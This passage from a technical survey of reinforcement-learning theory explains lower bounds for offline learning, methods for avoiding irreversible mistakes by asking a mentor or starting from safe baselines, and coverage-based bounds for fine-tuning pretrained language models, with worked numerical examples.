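With γ = 0.9, or a horizon of about ten steps, the same features give a loss of 10 if the constant is 1. The highest possible total reward is also 10, so the guarantee is empty. Even so, the algorithm would use on the order of 10¹⁴ samples. Lattimore and colleagues believe the factor of 1/(1 − γ)² can't be improved.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

With a fixed dataset, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the features are exactly right. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that every policy has a linear Q-function and that the data cover all d feature directions as evenly as possible. In supervised learning, these assumptions would be enough to predict well on any new inputs. But estimating the value of a given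 policy over H steps to within a constant can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples. With 100 features and ten steps, that is about 10¹⁷.

The environment is small, with two actions and a number of states roughly proportional to dH. At each step, the dataset covers d/2 ordinary states and omits one special state. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the d/2 ordinary ones divided by √(d/2). Because values are linear in the features, its value is √(d/2) times that of an ordinary state. Each ordinary state leads to the special state of the next step, so values grow by a factor of √(d/2) with each step back from the end. When d = 100, this factor is about 7, and over ten steps an average reward of three billionths at the end becomes a value of 1 at the start. Because the observed rewards are noisy, distinguishing that average from zero takes about 10¹⁷ samples.

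The bound also applies to finding a good policy, because a learner may have to choose between a fixed reward of 0.5 and entering such an environment, and it can't choose well without knowing what the environment is worth. Wang and colleagues conclude that offline learning needs either much stronger assumptions about the features or data close to what the policy would produce.

A better dataset would help here, because a table of a thousand or so states is easy to fill in if the data include all of them. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) considers the best dataset an expert could design. The expert knows every environment in the class but not which one is real, and the dataset gives exact rewards and transition probabilities for every state and action it includes. Even so, for tasks without a fixed end, the dataset may need about (1/(1 − γ))^d entries.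 With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and d = 20 features, that is 10²⁰ entries.

Noise plays no part in this bound. If θ is the unknown weight vector, φ the features of a state and action, and φ⁺ the features of what the policy does next, each entry gives the equation

$$\langle \phi - \gamma\phi^{+},\; \theta\rangle = r.$$

When φ⁺ points in the same direction as φ and is 1/γ times as long, the left side is zero for every θ, so the entry gives no information about the weights. In Zanette's environments, the relevant information lies in a tiny region of feature space whose location differs between environments. No dataset of reasonable size can cover every possible location, but in some of these environments an online learner can easily find the right one by following what it observes. Such a learner has no comparable advantage in fixed-horizon tasks, where exact feedback on dH suitable entries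 is enough to work out all the values.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that hardness doesn't require long horizons either. It assumes that the learner's class contains the right value function and that the data cover every state and action in reasonable proportion to how often any policy might visit it. Under these assumptions alone, no algorithm can learn efficiently when the number of states is very large, even with a horizon of three.

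### What Bellman completeness restores

Bellman completeness makes offline learning possible again when the class of value functions is linear. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives a fast algorithm that finds a policy nearly as good as any the dataset covers. The algorithm doesn't need data on bad policies, which is useful because people rarely collect much data on dangerous behavior, such as driving a car off a cliff. It is pessimistic, meaning it evaluates each policy in the worst environment consistent with the data.

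The guarantee tolerates errors, but at a price. If one step of backward value computation turns a linear function into one that is only within η of linear, the loss after n samples is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\eta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

multiplied by a measure of coverage and a polynomial in d and H. For an error of 0.0001, the square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger. Online learners can have a loss proportional to η itself. Golowich and Moitra prove that no offline algorithm can generally improve on the square root, even with two features and two steps.

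A simplified version of their proof shows where the extra loss comes from. Suppose the data show how the second feature affects the reward but not how the first does. A reference policy chooses with equal probability between two actions whose first features are +1 and −1. The unknown effect cancels on average, so the data cover this policy well. A learner that takes the action with the higher known value may be choosing based on a difference of size η, and the unknown effect can then reduce its reward by a constant amount. The learner could also choose at random, but it would then lose reward in other environments that fit the same data. The best compromise loses about √η.

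For more general classes of functions, Bellman completeness is not enough. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, assume that the class contains Q\*, that it is Bellman complete, and that the data cover the optimal policy. There are environments where coming within ε of the optimum still takes at least on the order of

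$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\min\left\{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|},\; \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

samples, where Δ is the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. With a trillion states, a gap of 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this is about ten million, ignoring constants. The requirement has no upper limit as the number of states grows and the gap shrinks. The result doesn't contradict that of Golowich and Moitra, because it doesn't apply to linear classes.

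The class in the proof contains only four functions. At the start, the agent chooses between two doors with average rewards of 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ, and the door with the higher average reward leads to room B. A familiar action gives a reward of 1 in room B and 0 in room A. Both rooms also offer two actions that don't appear in the data. In room A, one of these gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −2.

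An agent that knew everything would get a reward of 1 in either room, so the optimal values of the two doors differ only by Δ. An agent that has only the dataset can't safely use the unfamiliar actions, so it needs to reach room B. It can identify the right door either from the tiny difference in reward, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or by connecting the separate records of a journey when the same intermediate state appears twice, which takes about √|𝒮| samples. Until it has enough samples for one of these methods, it has to guess, and it loses about 1/2 on average.

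This example shows that even accurate value estimates can mislead someone judging safety. The agent may know Q\* to within 0.001 for both doors and still lose half a point, because Q\* assumes perfect behavior afterwards. Liu and colleagues show that learning becomes efficient again if the gap is large or if the objective includes a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy.

Liu and colleagues also propose a more cautious decision rule. Suppose the data leave two possible theories. Option x has value 1 and option y has value 0 under one theory, and these values are reversed under the other. Option z has value 0.99 under both. Their rule chooses z. A common form of pessimism instead picks the theory with the lowest optimal value and then the best option under that theory, so it chooses x or y and may get 0.

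### Can the data reveal that a model is wrong?

Steier's test of prediction errors on held-out data can miss failures in rarely visited states, such as the rewarding one in the binary tree. The test measures average error, whereas η is the largest error over all states and actions. An error of 1 in one state out of a million raises the average by only a millionth. Some guarantees for value iteration depend on average error, but they require data covering the states and actions that any policy might reach. Du and colleagues call this assumption quite limiting.

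An online agent can also run its finished policy and measure the reward. About 740 episodes are enough to estimate the average reward to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This test shows whether the policy performs worse than predicted, whatever the cause, but not how much better another policy would have done. Someone also has to accept the consequences of running the policy. An offline agent can't run this test, and estimating a policy's value from fixed data is the problem that Wang and colleagues proved to be exponentially hard.

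Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and holding a policy back if coverage is poor. He suggests two measures, which would give different results on the dataset of Wang and colleagues. Leverage scores measure how well the data cover each direction in feature space, and the dataset would get the best possible score. The other measure compares how often states appear in the data and under the policy, so it would show that the special states are missing, but those frequencies are hard to estimate in a large environment. Steier also says that Bellman completeness is rarely checkable in practice, and he lists offline learning with misspecified models among the open problems.

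### Settling for the best policy on a list

Agnostic reinforcement learning does not assume a correct model, so it avoids the problem of having a wrong one. The learner only has to come within ε of the best policy on a list. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses also allow for ignorance, but by leaving part of the environment unspecified.

This works well for a short list. With ten policies, an allowed shortfall of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the learner can run each policy about 1,200 times and choose the one with the highest average. The environment can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it resets after each episode and doesn't change.

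With a trillion policies, the same method takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ episodes. A supervised learner could use about 6,300 labelled examples to compare a trillion prediction rules, because each example tests every rule, whereas an episode tests only the policies that would have made the same choices.

Restricting the learner to a simple class of policies doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose a single feature is +1 for one button and −1 for the other. One weight per step then selects a button, so each of the 2^H codes for the silent keypad is a linear policy. Du and colleagues prove that even when a linear rule separates the best action from the alternative by a clear margin, the learner still needs on the order of min(2^H, 2^d) episodes to come within 1/4 of the optimum. But if it can watch an expert, polynomially many demonstrations are enough.

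Stronger access helps in some cases, such as the environments with hidden states that Krishnamurthy and colleagues study, but it doesn't improve the policies themselves. If every policy on the list causes harm in one episode out of ten, an agnostic guarantee allows that rate of harm. Adding a cautious policy raises the standard the learner has to meet, but the learner may still try dangerous policies while comparing them.

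### What would settle the disagreement?

Researchers could measure how η√d changes as the number of learned features grows. In a simulator small enough to calculate the true values exactly, they could train feature maps of increasing size and search for the state, action and policy with the largest error. If the largest error they find shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, guarantees of this kind get weaker as the feature maps grow. A faster decline would be encouraging but less conclusive, because the search might have missed the worst case.

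For offline learning, the corresponding experiment would estimate the values of many policies from fixed logs, run the policies, and compare the estimates with the results at horizons of 10, 20 and 40 steps. If the errors multiply by a roughly constant factor with each step, the amplification that Wang and colleagues describe occurs outside their construction. If the errors grow only in proportion to the horizon, the data probably contain structure that the lower bounds leave out, and theorists could try to identify it.

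Proving whether the loss becomes proportional to η when the data cover an optimal policy could also narrow the disagreement. Golowich and Moitra leave this question open; the reference policy in their square-root bound is not the optimal one. If the two are proportional, the loss from an error of 0.0001 would be a small multiple of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, although the multiple would still depend on coverage, d and H.

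## Can an agent learn without irreversible mistakes?

Most guarantees for online learners assume the agent can recover from any mistake. But a surgical robot that cuts the wrong artery cannot undo the harm. A guarantee for such a robot has to limit the mistakes it makes while it is still learning.

### One bit that nobody can afford to learn

Theorists usually assume either that the environment contains no traps or that it resets after each episode. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a less obvious version of the second assumption, which redefines regret to compare the agent with the optimal policy only from the states the agent has already reached. Under this definition, an agent that has driven off a cliff has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. She adds that algorithms with low regret in this sense, over sufficiently general classes,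 eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

Two small worlds show why some such assumption is necessary. In world 1, action A leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and action B leads to 0 forever. In world 2, A leads to 0 and B to 1. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in takes A with probability p. It expects to lose a fraction 1 − p of the attainable reward in world 1 and a fraction p in world 2. These fractions add to 1, so in at least one world the agent expects to lose at least half the attainable reward, which is at least 500,000 over a million steps.

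The exponential lower bounds concern hidden information that takes too long to find. Here the hidden information is a single bit, which the agent learns from its first action, too late to use it. Structure doesn't help either, since both worlds are already deterministic, have three states and a large gap in value between the actions, and count as linear MDPs with one feature per state-action pair.

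### Planning with traps

An agent with a prior can still maximize its expected reward. If it gives world 1 a probability of 0.9, it takes A and expects 90% of the attainable reward. This aim is well defined, but it guarantees nothing in world 2. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also notes that with traps, even an approximate solution is NP-hard to find for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

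A construction from 3-SAT shows why avoiding traps can be computationally hard. It uses a formula with, say, 100 variables and 400 clauses, and 400 equally likely hypotheses, one for each clause. The agent sets the variables one at a time. Under the hypothesis for a given clause, the first choice that satisfies the clause sends the agent to a state with a reward of 1 forever. If no choice satisfies it, the agent falls into a trap after the last variable. Before either outcome, the agent sees only which variable comes next, so its plan is effectively one fixed assignment, and its chance of avoiding the trap is the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies. By Håstad's theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the best possible fraction, unless P = NP.

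"A small number" here means one that grows with the size of the problem. Planning is easy with ten deterministic hypotheses, because the agent only has to track which of the 2^10 possible sets of hypotheses still fits its observations. But 400 hypotheses give 2^400 possible sets, which is too many to enumerate.

Without traps, an agent can avoid most of this planning. It can pick a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, act on it for a while, and try another if the first turns out to be wrong. This method, posterior sampling, approaches the best average performance in the long run. It can fail when there are traps, because the agent may fall into one while acting on a wrong hypothesis and be unable to recover.

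Kosoy leaves open whether good approximations exist and whether the problem is even harder than NP. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) studies a related problem in which an adversary picks the environment from a fixed list and the agent may see only part of the state. It shows that planning over a finite horizon is NP-complete if transitions and observations are deterministic, and PSPACE-complete in general. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

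### Asking a mentor

An agent can't safely discover a trap by itself, so it has to get the information from somewhere else. In the two-world example, asking one question of someone who knows the answer is enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how many questions an agent needs to ask in more complex worlds.

In their model, the agent receives an input x at each of T steps, such as a patient's scan, and chooses an action. The payoff μ(x, y) of action y is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes payoffs, because people see only whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It can, however, ask a mentor, who shows what their own policy π^m would do with the current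 input. The regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps minus the agent's.

Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. Ordinary regret bounds guarantee only a small average loss, which is far too weak here. Suppose an agent errs on 1,000 of a million steps, and each error carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Its average loss per step is one in 100,000, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.004%.

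The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to inputs it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

The mentor's action for a similar input is therefore almost as safe as the right one. For example, the treatment a doctor chose for a 3 mm spot on a scan is probably also acceptable for a 3.1 mm spot. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even under the favorable conditions of their main theorem.

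### Why rare questions are not enough in general

Local generalization alone isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. If the fraction of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question goes to zero, then in the worst case the regret goes to 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would.

In the proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the designer of the environment divides this range into f equal sections. A coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section. The right action carries no risk, while the wrong one carries no risk at the section's edges and a risk of L/(2f) in the middle, the most that local generalization permits. An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it has not asked.

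The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent can ask once in each, and with as many sections as steps, wrong actions carry so little risk that the total stays small. Suppose L = 1, and the agent asks 10,000 questions in 100 million steps. With a million sections, it can ask in at most 1% of them. In the rest, it is wrong about half of the time, and each wrong action carries a risk of one in four million on average and one in two million at most. Over the whole run these risks add up to about 12, which leaves a survival chance of roughly four in a million.

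The agent fails even if it knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance. The mentor's policy could be any of 2^f patterns, so the agent can't use what it learns in one section to predict the mentor's policy in another.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The positive theorem restricts those patterns by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's policy and satisfies one of two conditions, stated here for two actions.

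The class may have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing each input after seeing the learner's previous answers. A class of a trillion policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most 39, because a learner that follows the majority of the remaining policies eliminates at least half of them with every mistake.

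Alternatively, the class may have a finite VC dimension, provided the inputs are "smooth". The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies can produce every possible combination of actions. Policies that choose 0 below some threshold and 1 above it have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy chooses 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, since an adversary can keep choosing the midpoint of the interval in which the threshold may still lie and declare each guess wrong. Smoothness prevents this by letting the adversary choose only the distribution from which an input is drawn, and no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. The adversary therefore cannot reliably place inputs in ever smaller intervals.

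The algorithm combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a rule for unfamiliar inputs.

1. The agent replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each an equal weight.
2. At random steps, with a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. At other steps, it draws a policy from the list according to the weights and looks at the action this policy proposes.
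4. If the agent has a stored example of the mentor taking that action on a sufficiently similar input, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small, and the similarity check keeps each mistake cheap. If inputs are points in n dimensions and d is whichever of the two dimensions applies, then up to logarithmic factors

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \;\lesssim\; \frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}.$$

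(Under the Littlestone condition, σ drops out.) The number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again leaving out other factors.

Ignoring those factors, with n = 1 and a billion steps, the agent makes about 1,000 mistakes, each with a risk of at most one in a million. The total risk is at most about 0.1%, and the agent asks on about 3% of steps. With ten dimensions, it would ask on about 61% of steps, because familiar examples have to cover a much larger space.

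Plaut and colleagues summarize the result by saying that a policy class learnable without catastrophic risk is also learnable when that risk is present, if the agent can ask for help. This holds for the number of questions, but we can conclude little from it about computing time, which grows in proportion to the length of the list of policies. For a Littlestone dimension of 10 and a million steps, the list may contain 10⁵⁴ policies.

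### Learning in an MDP without resets

Avoiding catastrophe is not enough, since an agent that does nothing useful may also avoid it. The 2024 model also takes the inputs as given when it compares the agent with the mentor, whereas in an MDP the agent's actions affect which states it meets next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets.

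The comparison is between the total rewards that the mentor and the agent earn when each runs separately for T steps from the same starting state. An agent that enters a trap keeps falling further behind, because the mentor continues to collect rewards elsewhere. Local generalization now applies to transitions, so taking the action the mentor would take in a similar state has to lead to nearly the same distribution of next states as taking the mentor's action for the current state.

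The algorithm is almost the same, and the main new step is in the proof. Since the agent never observes payoffs, its behavior doesn't depend on them, and a single run satisfies the earlier safety bound for every admissible payoff function at once. The proof can therefore choose a payoff that tracks the probability of reaching a particular set of states. It follows that the agent reaches any set of good states almost as often as the mentor does. The total difference in these probabilities is at most about T^(−1/(2n+2)), and a departure from the mentor's course can cost at most T. The regret and the number of questions therefore both grow as

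$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

up to logarithms and factors such as d, L and the spread of the states.

Both averages go to zero, but very slowly when states have many dimensions. Without the extra factors, the agent must take the following number of steps before it asks on less than 1% of them.

| Dimensions n | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n. They suggest giving the agent a dataset at the start so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

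The smoothness condition is also more demanding in an MDP, because it restricts the environment's transitions. If transitions are deterministic, all the probability falls on one next state, so the condition can hold only if the agent can reach at most 1/σ states. If it can reach more, the guarantee requires a policy class with finite Littlestone dimension.

### Delegating to an adviser who is safe but mediocre

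Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning is an earlier solution for a smaller class of environments. The true environment is one of N finite MDPs, and each hypothesis also specifies how the adviser behaves. In every state, the adviser avoids all actions that lead into traps and, with probability greater than ε, takes an action that is optimal in the long run. The adviser can therefore be quite bad at the task.

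The agent works in intervals. At the start of each, it samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the policy that is optimal under that hypothesis. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe whichever of them is true, and the agent takes it. If not, the agent lets the adviser act for that step and learns from what the adviser does.

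In the two-world example, the adviser never takes B in world 1 and never takes A in world 2. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates once and learns which world it is in from the adviser's action.

For a planning horizon of h steps, Kosoy proves that regret against the optimal policy grows as h^(3/4) and the number of delegations grows as h^(1/4). The optimal policy is a stronger benchmark than the one Plaut and colleagues use. An adviser who takes the best action only one time in ten would lose a constant share of the reward, but the agent learns which of the adviser's safe actions is best and then takes it every time, so its average loss goes to zero as h grows.

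The constants are large, though. Suppose there are 100 hypotheses and ten actions, the adviser is right one time in ten, and a non-fatal error loses about nine steps' worth of reward. If the unstated constant is 1, the average loss falls below 0.1 only when the horizon reaches about 10¹⁹ steps. The agent also has to update its beliefs about every hypothesis, so the list of hypotheses can't be very long.

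Kosoy's regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses, the number of actions and the loss from non-fatal errors. It doesn't explicitly contain the number of states, although Plaut and colleagues describe it as growing linearly with that number. More importantly, her hypotheses form a finite list of finite MDPs, while Plaut and colleagues allow states that never recur.

### An agent that fears the unfamiliar

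Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the assumption of an MDP. Their agent is a variant of AIXI, so it considers every computable environment. They cite a result that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, even those that destroy it. Outside help therefore seems necessary in this setting.

The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or lower. With L = 100, this happens if even the best plan has a 2% chance of a −100 reward at every later step and otherwise yields 1. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less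 and less often, so that it notices good strategies it would not have tried.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or outperforms the best of its mentors on almost all steps. For safety, they prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has triggered it. For example, if "an email goes to an outside address" is simple enough, the agent's policy won't send such an email until a mentor has sent one. After that, the guarantee no longer restricts these emails, and it never restricts dangers that take a long description to specify.

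No computer can run this agent exactly. Its performance bound also takes a very long time to become informative, although the safety result has no such delay. With one mentor, L = 100 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the performance bound doesn't rule out the agent losing everything for the first 2 × 10¹⁹ steps.

### Starting from what is already safe

When no mentor is available, an agent can start from a policy or a set of actions that its designers know to be safe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls one version of this "Expanding Safety Envelope". Exploring the known safe actions may reveal that others are safe, and exploring those may reveal more. For example, a robot that loads a bridge might measure how far the bridge bends under one tonne and conclude that two tonnes are safe. The guarantee would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions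 the agent can discover to be safe in this way.

The method does not help in the two-world example, because there is no safe action to start from and the agent cannot learn what either action does before taking it. Kosoy also notes that under a rich prior an agent can establish safety only approximately, because some hypothesis will usually predict that the two-tonne load breaks the bridge. She presents the approach as a research direction, not a finished theorem.

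*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves a result for the simplest safe action, doing nothing. At each step the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on inputs like those it was trained on, and its reward can change only at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar. Trying it on a slightly unfamiliar input therefore risks only a limited loss.

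The algorithm commits only within a certain distance of the familiar inputs, and stops committing wherever the evidence shows that it does harm. For independent inputs from any fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero, but the rate again gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions grows. An agent that always tries the policy on the first input can have an infinite expected loss if extreme inputs are common enough. If every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can do well, because the policy may be excellent or disastrous there, as in the two worlds, and the agent can only abstain.

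Other safe-baseline methods, which Liaw and Plaut review, usually assume that a single step can do only limited harm and that the baseline stays below the permitted level of harm by a known margin. The agent can use this margin to explore. Suppose the limit is an average harm of 1%, the baseline causes 0.2%, and an untested action causes at most 100%. The agent can then take an untested action on about 0.8% of steps and stay within the limit, but in 1,000 steps it tries about eight actions that could each be fatal. Such guarantees suit harms that add up, like wear on a machine, much better than harms that end the run.

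### What a safe benchmark gives up

Most of these guarantees compare the agent with a mentor or a safe baseline, so the lower bounds on exploration need not apply. In the leaking complete graph, an agent on its own must search exponentially many doors to come close to the optimum. It can avoid this search by asking a mentor who knows the hidden door. If the mentor only knows to take each room's own door for a reward of 1/8, the agent can match that reward without searching. Kosoy's agent does aim for the optimum, but only because its adviser regularly demonstrates optimal actions.

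An agent that relies on a mentor to avoid irreversible mistakes can't go far beyond what the mentor would do. Plaut and colleagues don't guarantee performance above the mentor's level. Kosoy's agent can be more consistent than its adviser, and Ebtekar and Cohen's can plan better than its mentors, but both depend on people to try anything new first. For example, a medical agent could not use a treatment that no doctor would ever try, even if it would cure the patient.

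The agent also inherits the mentor's errors. A mentor with a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal error per step has only a 0.005% chance of lasting 100,000 steps, so even an agent that is certain to fail has almost no regret compared with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. A mentor may also be less reliable in situations the agent created. A careful engineer rarely makes a fatal mistake in a plant they designed, but may well make one when an AI asks for help halfway through building a reactor that the engineer doesn't understand.

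Finally, the mentor's policy has to belong to a class the agent can learn. For common neural networks, the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. With a billion weights, even for one-dimensional states, the 2025 regret bound becomes informative only after about 10⁴⁴ steps if L and the unstated constants are 1. A smaller class might not contain the mentor's policy, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

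This also assumes that the agent can tell how similar a new state is to the ones it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. An imperfect detector will sometimes classify a new situation as familiar, and the agent will then act without asking when the proof requires it to ask.

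## Does a pretrained model remove the obstacle?

Today's AI agents usually start from a model pretrained to predict vast amounts of text and code. On one view, this makes the lower bounds irrelevant. The proofs rely on a good action that the learner has no reason to try first, but pretraining often supplies a reason by teaching the model a great deal about how the world works.

The opposing view is that prior knowledge only moves the difficulty elsewhere. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a good answer that the model already gives occasionally, but if the model almost never gives it, the search may take as long as ever. Skill at prediction doesn't guarantee easy exploration either, since Golowich and colleagues built environments where exploring is much harder than predicting. The disagreement is therefore about how much probability a model already gives to good answers, which is again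 a question of coverage, but by a model instead of a dataset.

### Measuring what a base model covers

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study a learner that receives a prompt, produces a whole response and gets a reward between 0 and R_max. There are far too many possible responses to list, so the learner has to sample them. In each query it names a prompt and receives one response from the base model π_ref, together with that response's d features. A stronger version of the query also lets it sample from any adjusted model it is considering. The number of sampling queries, T_comp, is a proxy for computing time, and the number of reward queries, T_data, measures how much data the learner uses.

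The adjusted models form a "linear softmax" class. Each has d weights θ and gives response y to prompt x with probability

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta\big),$$

where φ(x, y) is the list of features. This resembles retraining only the last layer of a network. The number β sets the price of departing from the base model. The learner maximizes its expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far its distribution of responses has moved. The best policy under this penalty, π\*, multiplies each response's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

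The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which π\* raises the probability of any response:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance.

Suppose a prompt has a single correct answer, which is 200 steps long. That answer earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. As long as the steps so far are right, the base model gets the next step right with probability 0.9, so it produces the whole answer with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. With β = 0.04, the reward multiplies that probability by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. This gives the correct answer a weight of about 51, compared with about 1 for all other answers combined. After rescaling, π\* gives the correct answer about 98% of the time. The coverage coefficient is 0.98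 divided by 7 in 10 billion, or about 1.4 billion. The base model may thus have to write more than a billion answers before it produces a correct one.

A small coefficient can mean that π\* rarely answers correctly. With β = 0.1, the coefficient in this example falls to about 22,000, but only because the penalty is so heavy that π\* gives the correct answer about once in 64,000 attempts. The base model already meets that target almost perfectly.

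### Little data, much computing

Learning need not require a lot of data when coverage is poor. Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm called XPO that gets within ε of the best regularized policy after observing about d²/ε² rewards, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of coverage. But XPO adds an exploration bonus to its training objective, and nobody knows how to optimize that objective in polynomial time. A simpler method, which samples from the current model and learns from those samples, runs quickly in each round but can need about as many rewards as the coverage coefficient.

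Computing time is a different matter. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework that uses a reasonable amount of data needs about

$$T_{\text{comp}} \;\gtrsim\; \min\{\,C_{\text{cov}},\; \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\,\}$$

sampling queries. The second term is a ceiling that the coefficient can never exceed, so for the 200-step answer the formula gives 1.4 billion. The proof hides one good response to one prompt. The learner can draw from the base model until that response appears, or it can guess weights θ that point towards it, which takes a number of guesses exponential in d.

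The full theorem gives a somewhat weaker bound than this summary. It uses exp(1/(2β)) in place of the ceiling. For β = 0.04, that expression is about 270,000, and the bound reaches this figure only when there are at least about 15,600 features. The example therefore shows how the bound grows, not the exact minimum for a model of that size.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs little data and whose computing time depends on coverage only polynomially.

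1. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model, but requests rewards only when the difference between a pair's features points in a direction that earlier pairs barely cover. There are only d directions, so the requests soon stop, however many pairs it draws.
2. It fits weights that predict the rewards.
3. It draws more responses from the base model and keeps those with high predicted rewards more often, disregarding predictions in directions that the first stage left uncertain. It requests rewards for what it keeps, refits the weights and repeats.

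With 100 features, the leading terms of the bound allow about six million reward queries for the 200-step answer, compared with 1.4 billion for a learner that checks every sample. The algorithm saves only on reward queries. Its bound on samples is about 3 × 10²⁵, far more than plain trial and error would need, and the finished policy may still draw over a billion responses from the base model each time it answers. The algorithm suits problems where rewards are hard to obtain and the base model is already fairly good.

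SpannerSampling filters responses as it draws them, so it uses extra computation when answering. Foster and colleagues argue that changes made only during training can't achieve the same result. Their theorem states that no algorithm that always explores with a model from the linear softmax class can be efficient in both data and computation. But their proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which has been refuted, so the proof no longer establishes the theorem. The coverage bound only counts queries and doesn't depend on any such hypothesis.

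### Searching one step at a time

Although the base model in the example almost never finishes the answer, it nearly always gets the next step right. Foster and colleagues define a second coefficient that compares π\* with the base model on each next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. If each step is one token, this coefficient is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

A multi-turn version of SpannerSampling uses this. It restarts from partial responses, works backwards from the last token, and keeps a small set of informative beginnings for each position. It receives rewards only for complete responses, and the numbers of samples and rewards it needs are polynomial in the per-token coefficient, the response length and the other parameters.

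This result also assumes that π\* chooses every next token by a linear softmax rule, which linear rewards don't imply. For example, the features of a half-written proof would have to show how promising it is, and that takes much more knowledge than scoring a finished proof. The condition is similar to linear Q\*, and the learner's freedom to restart plays the same role here as in the positive results for linear Q\* with a gap.

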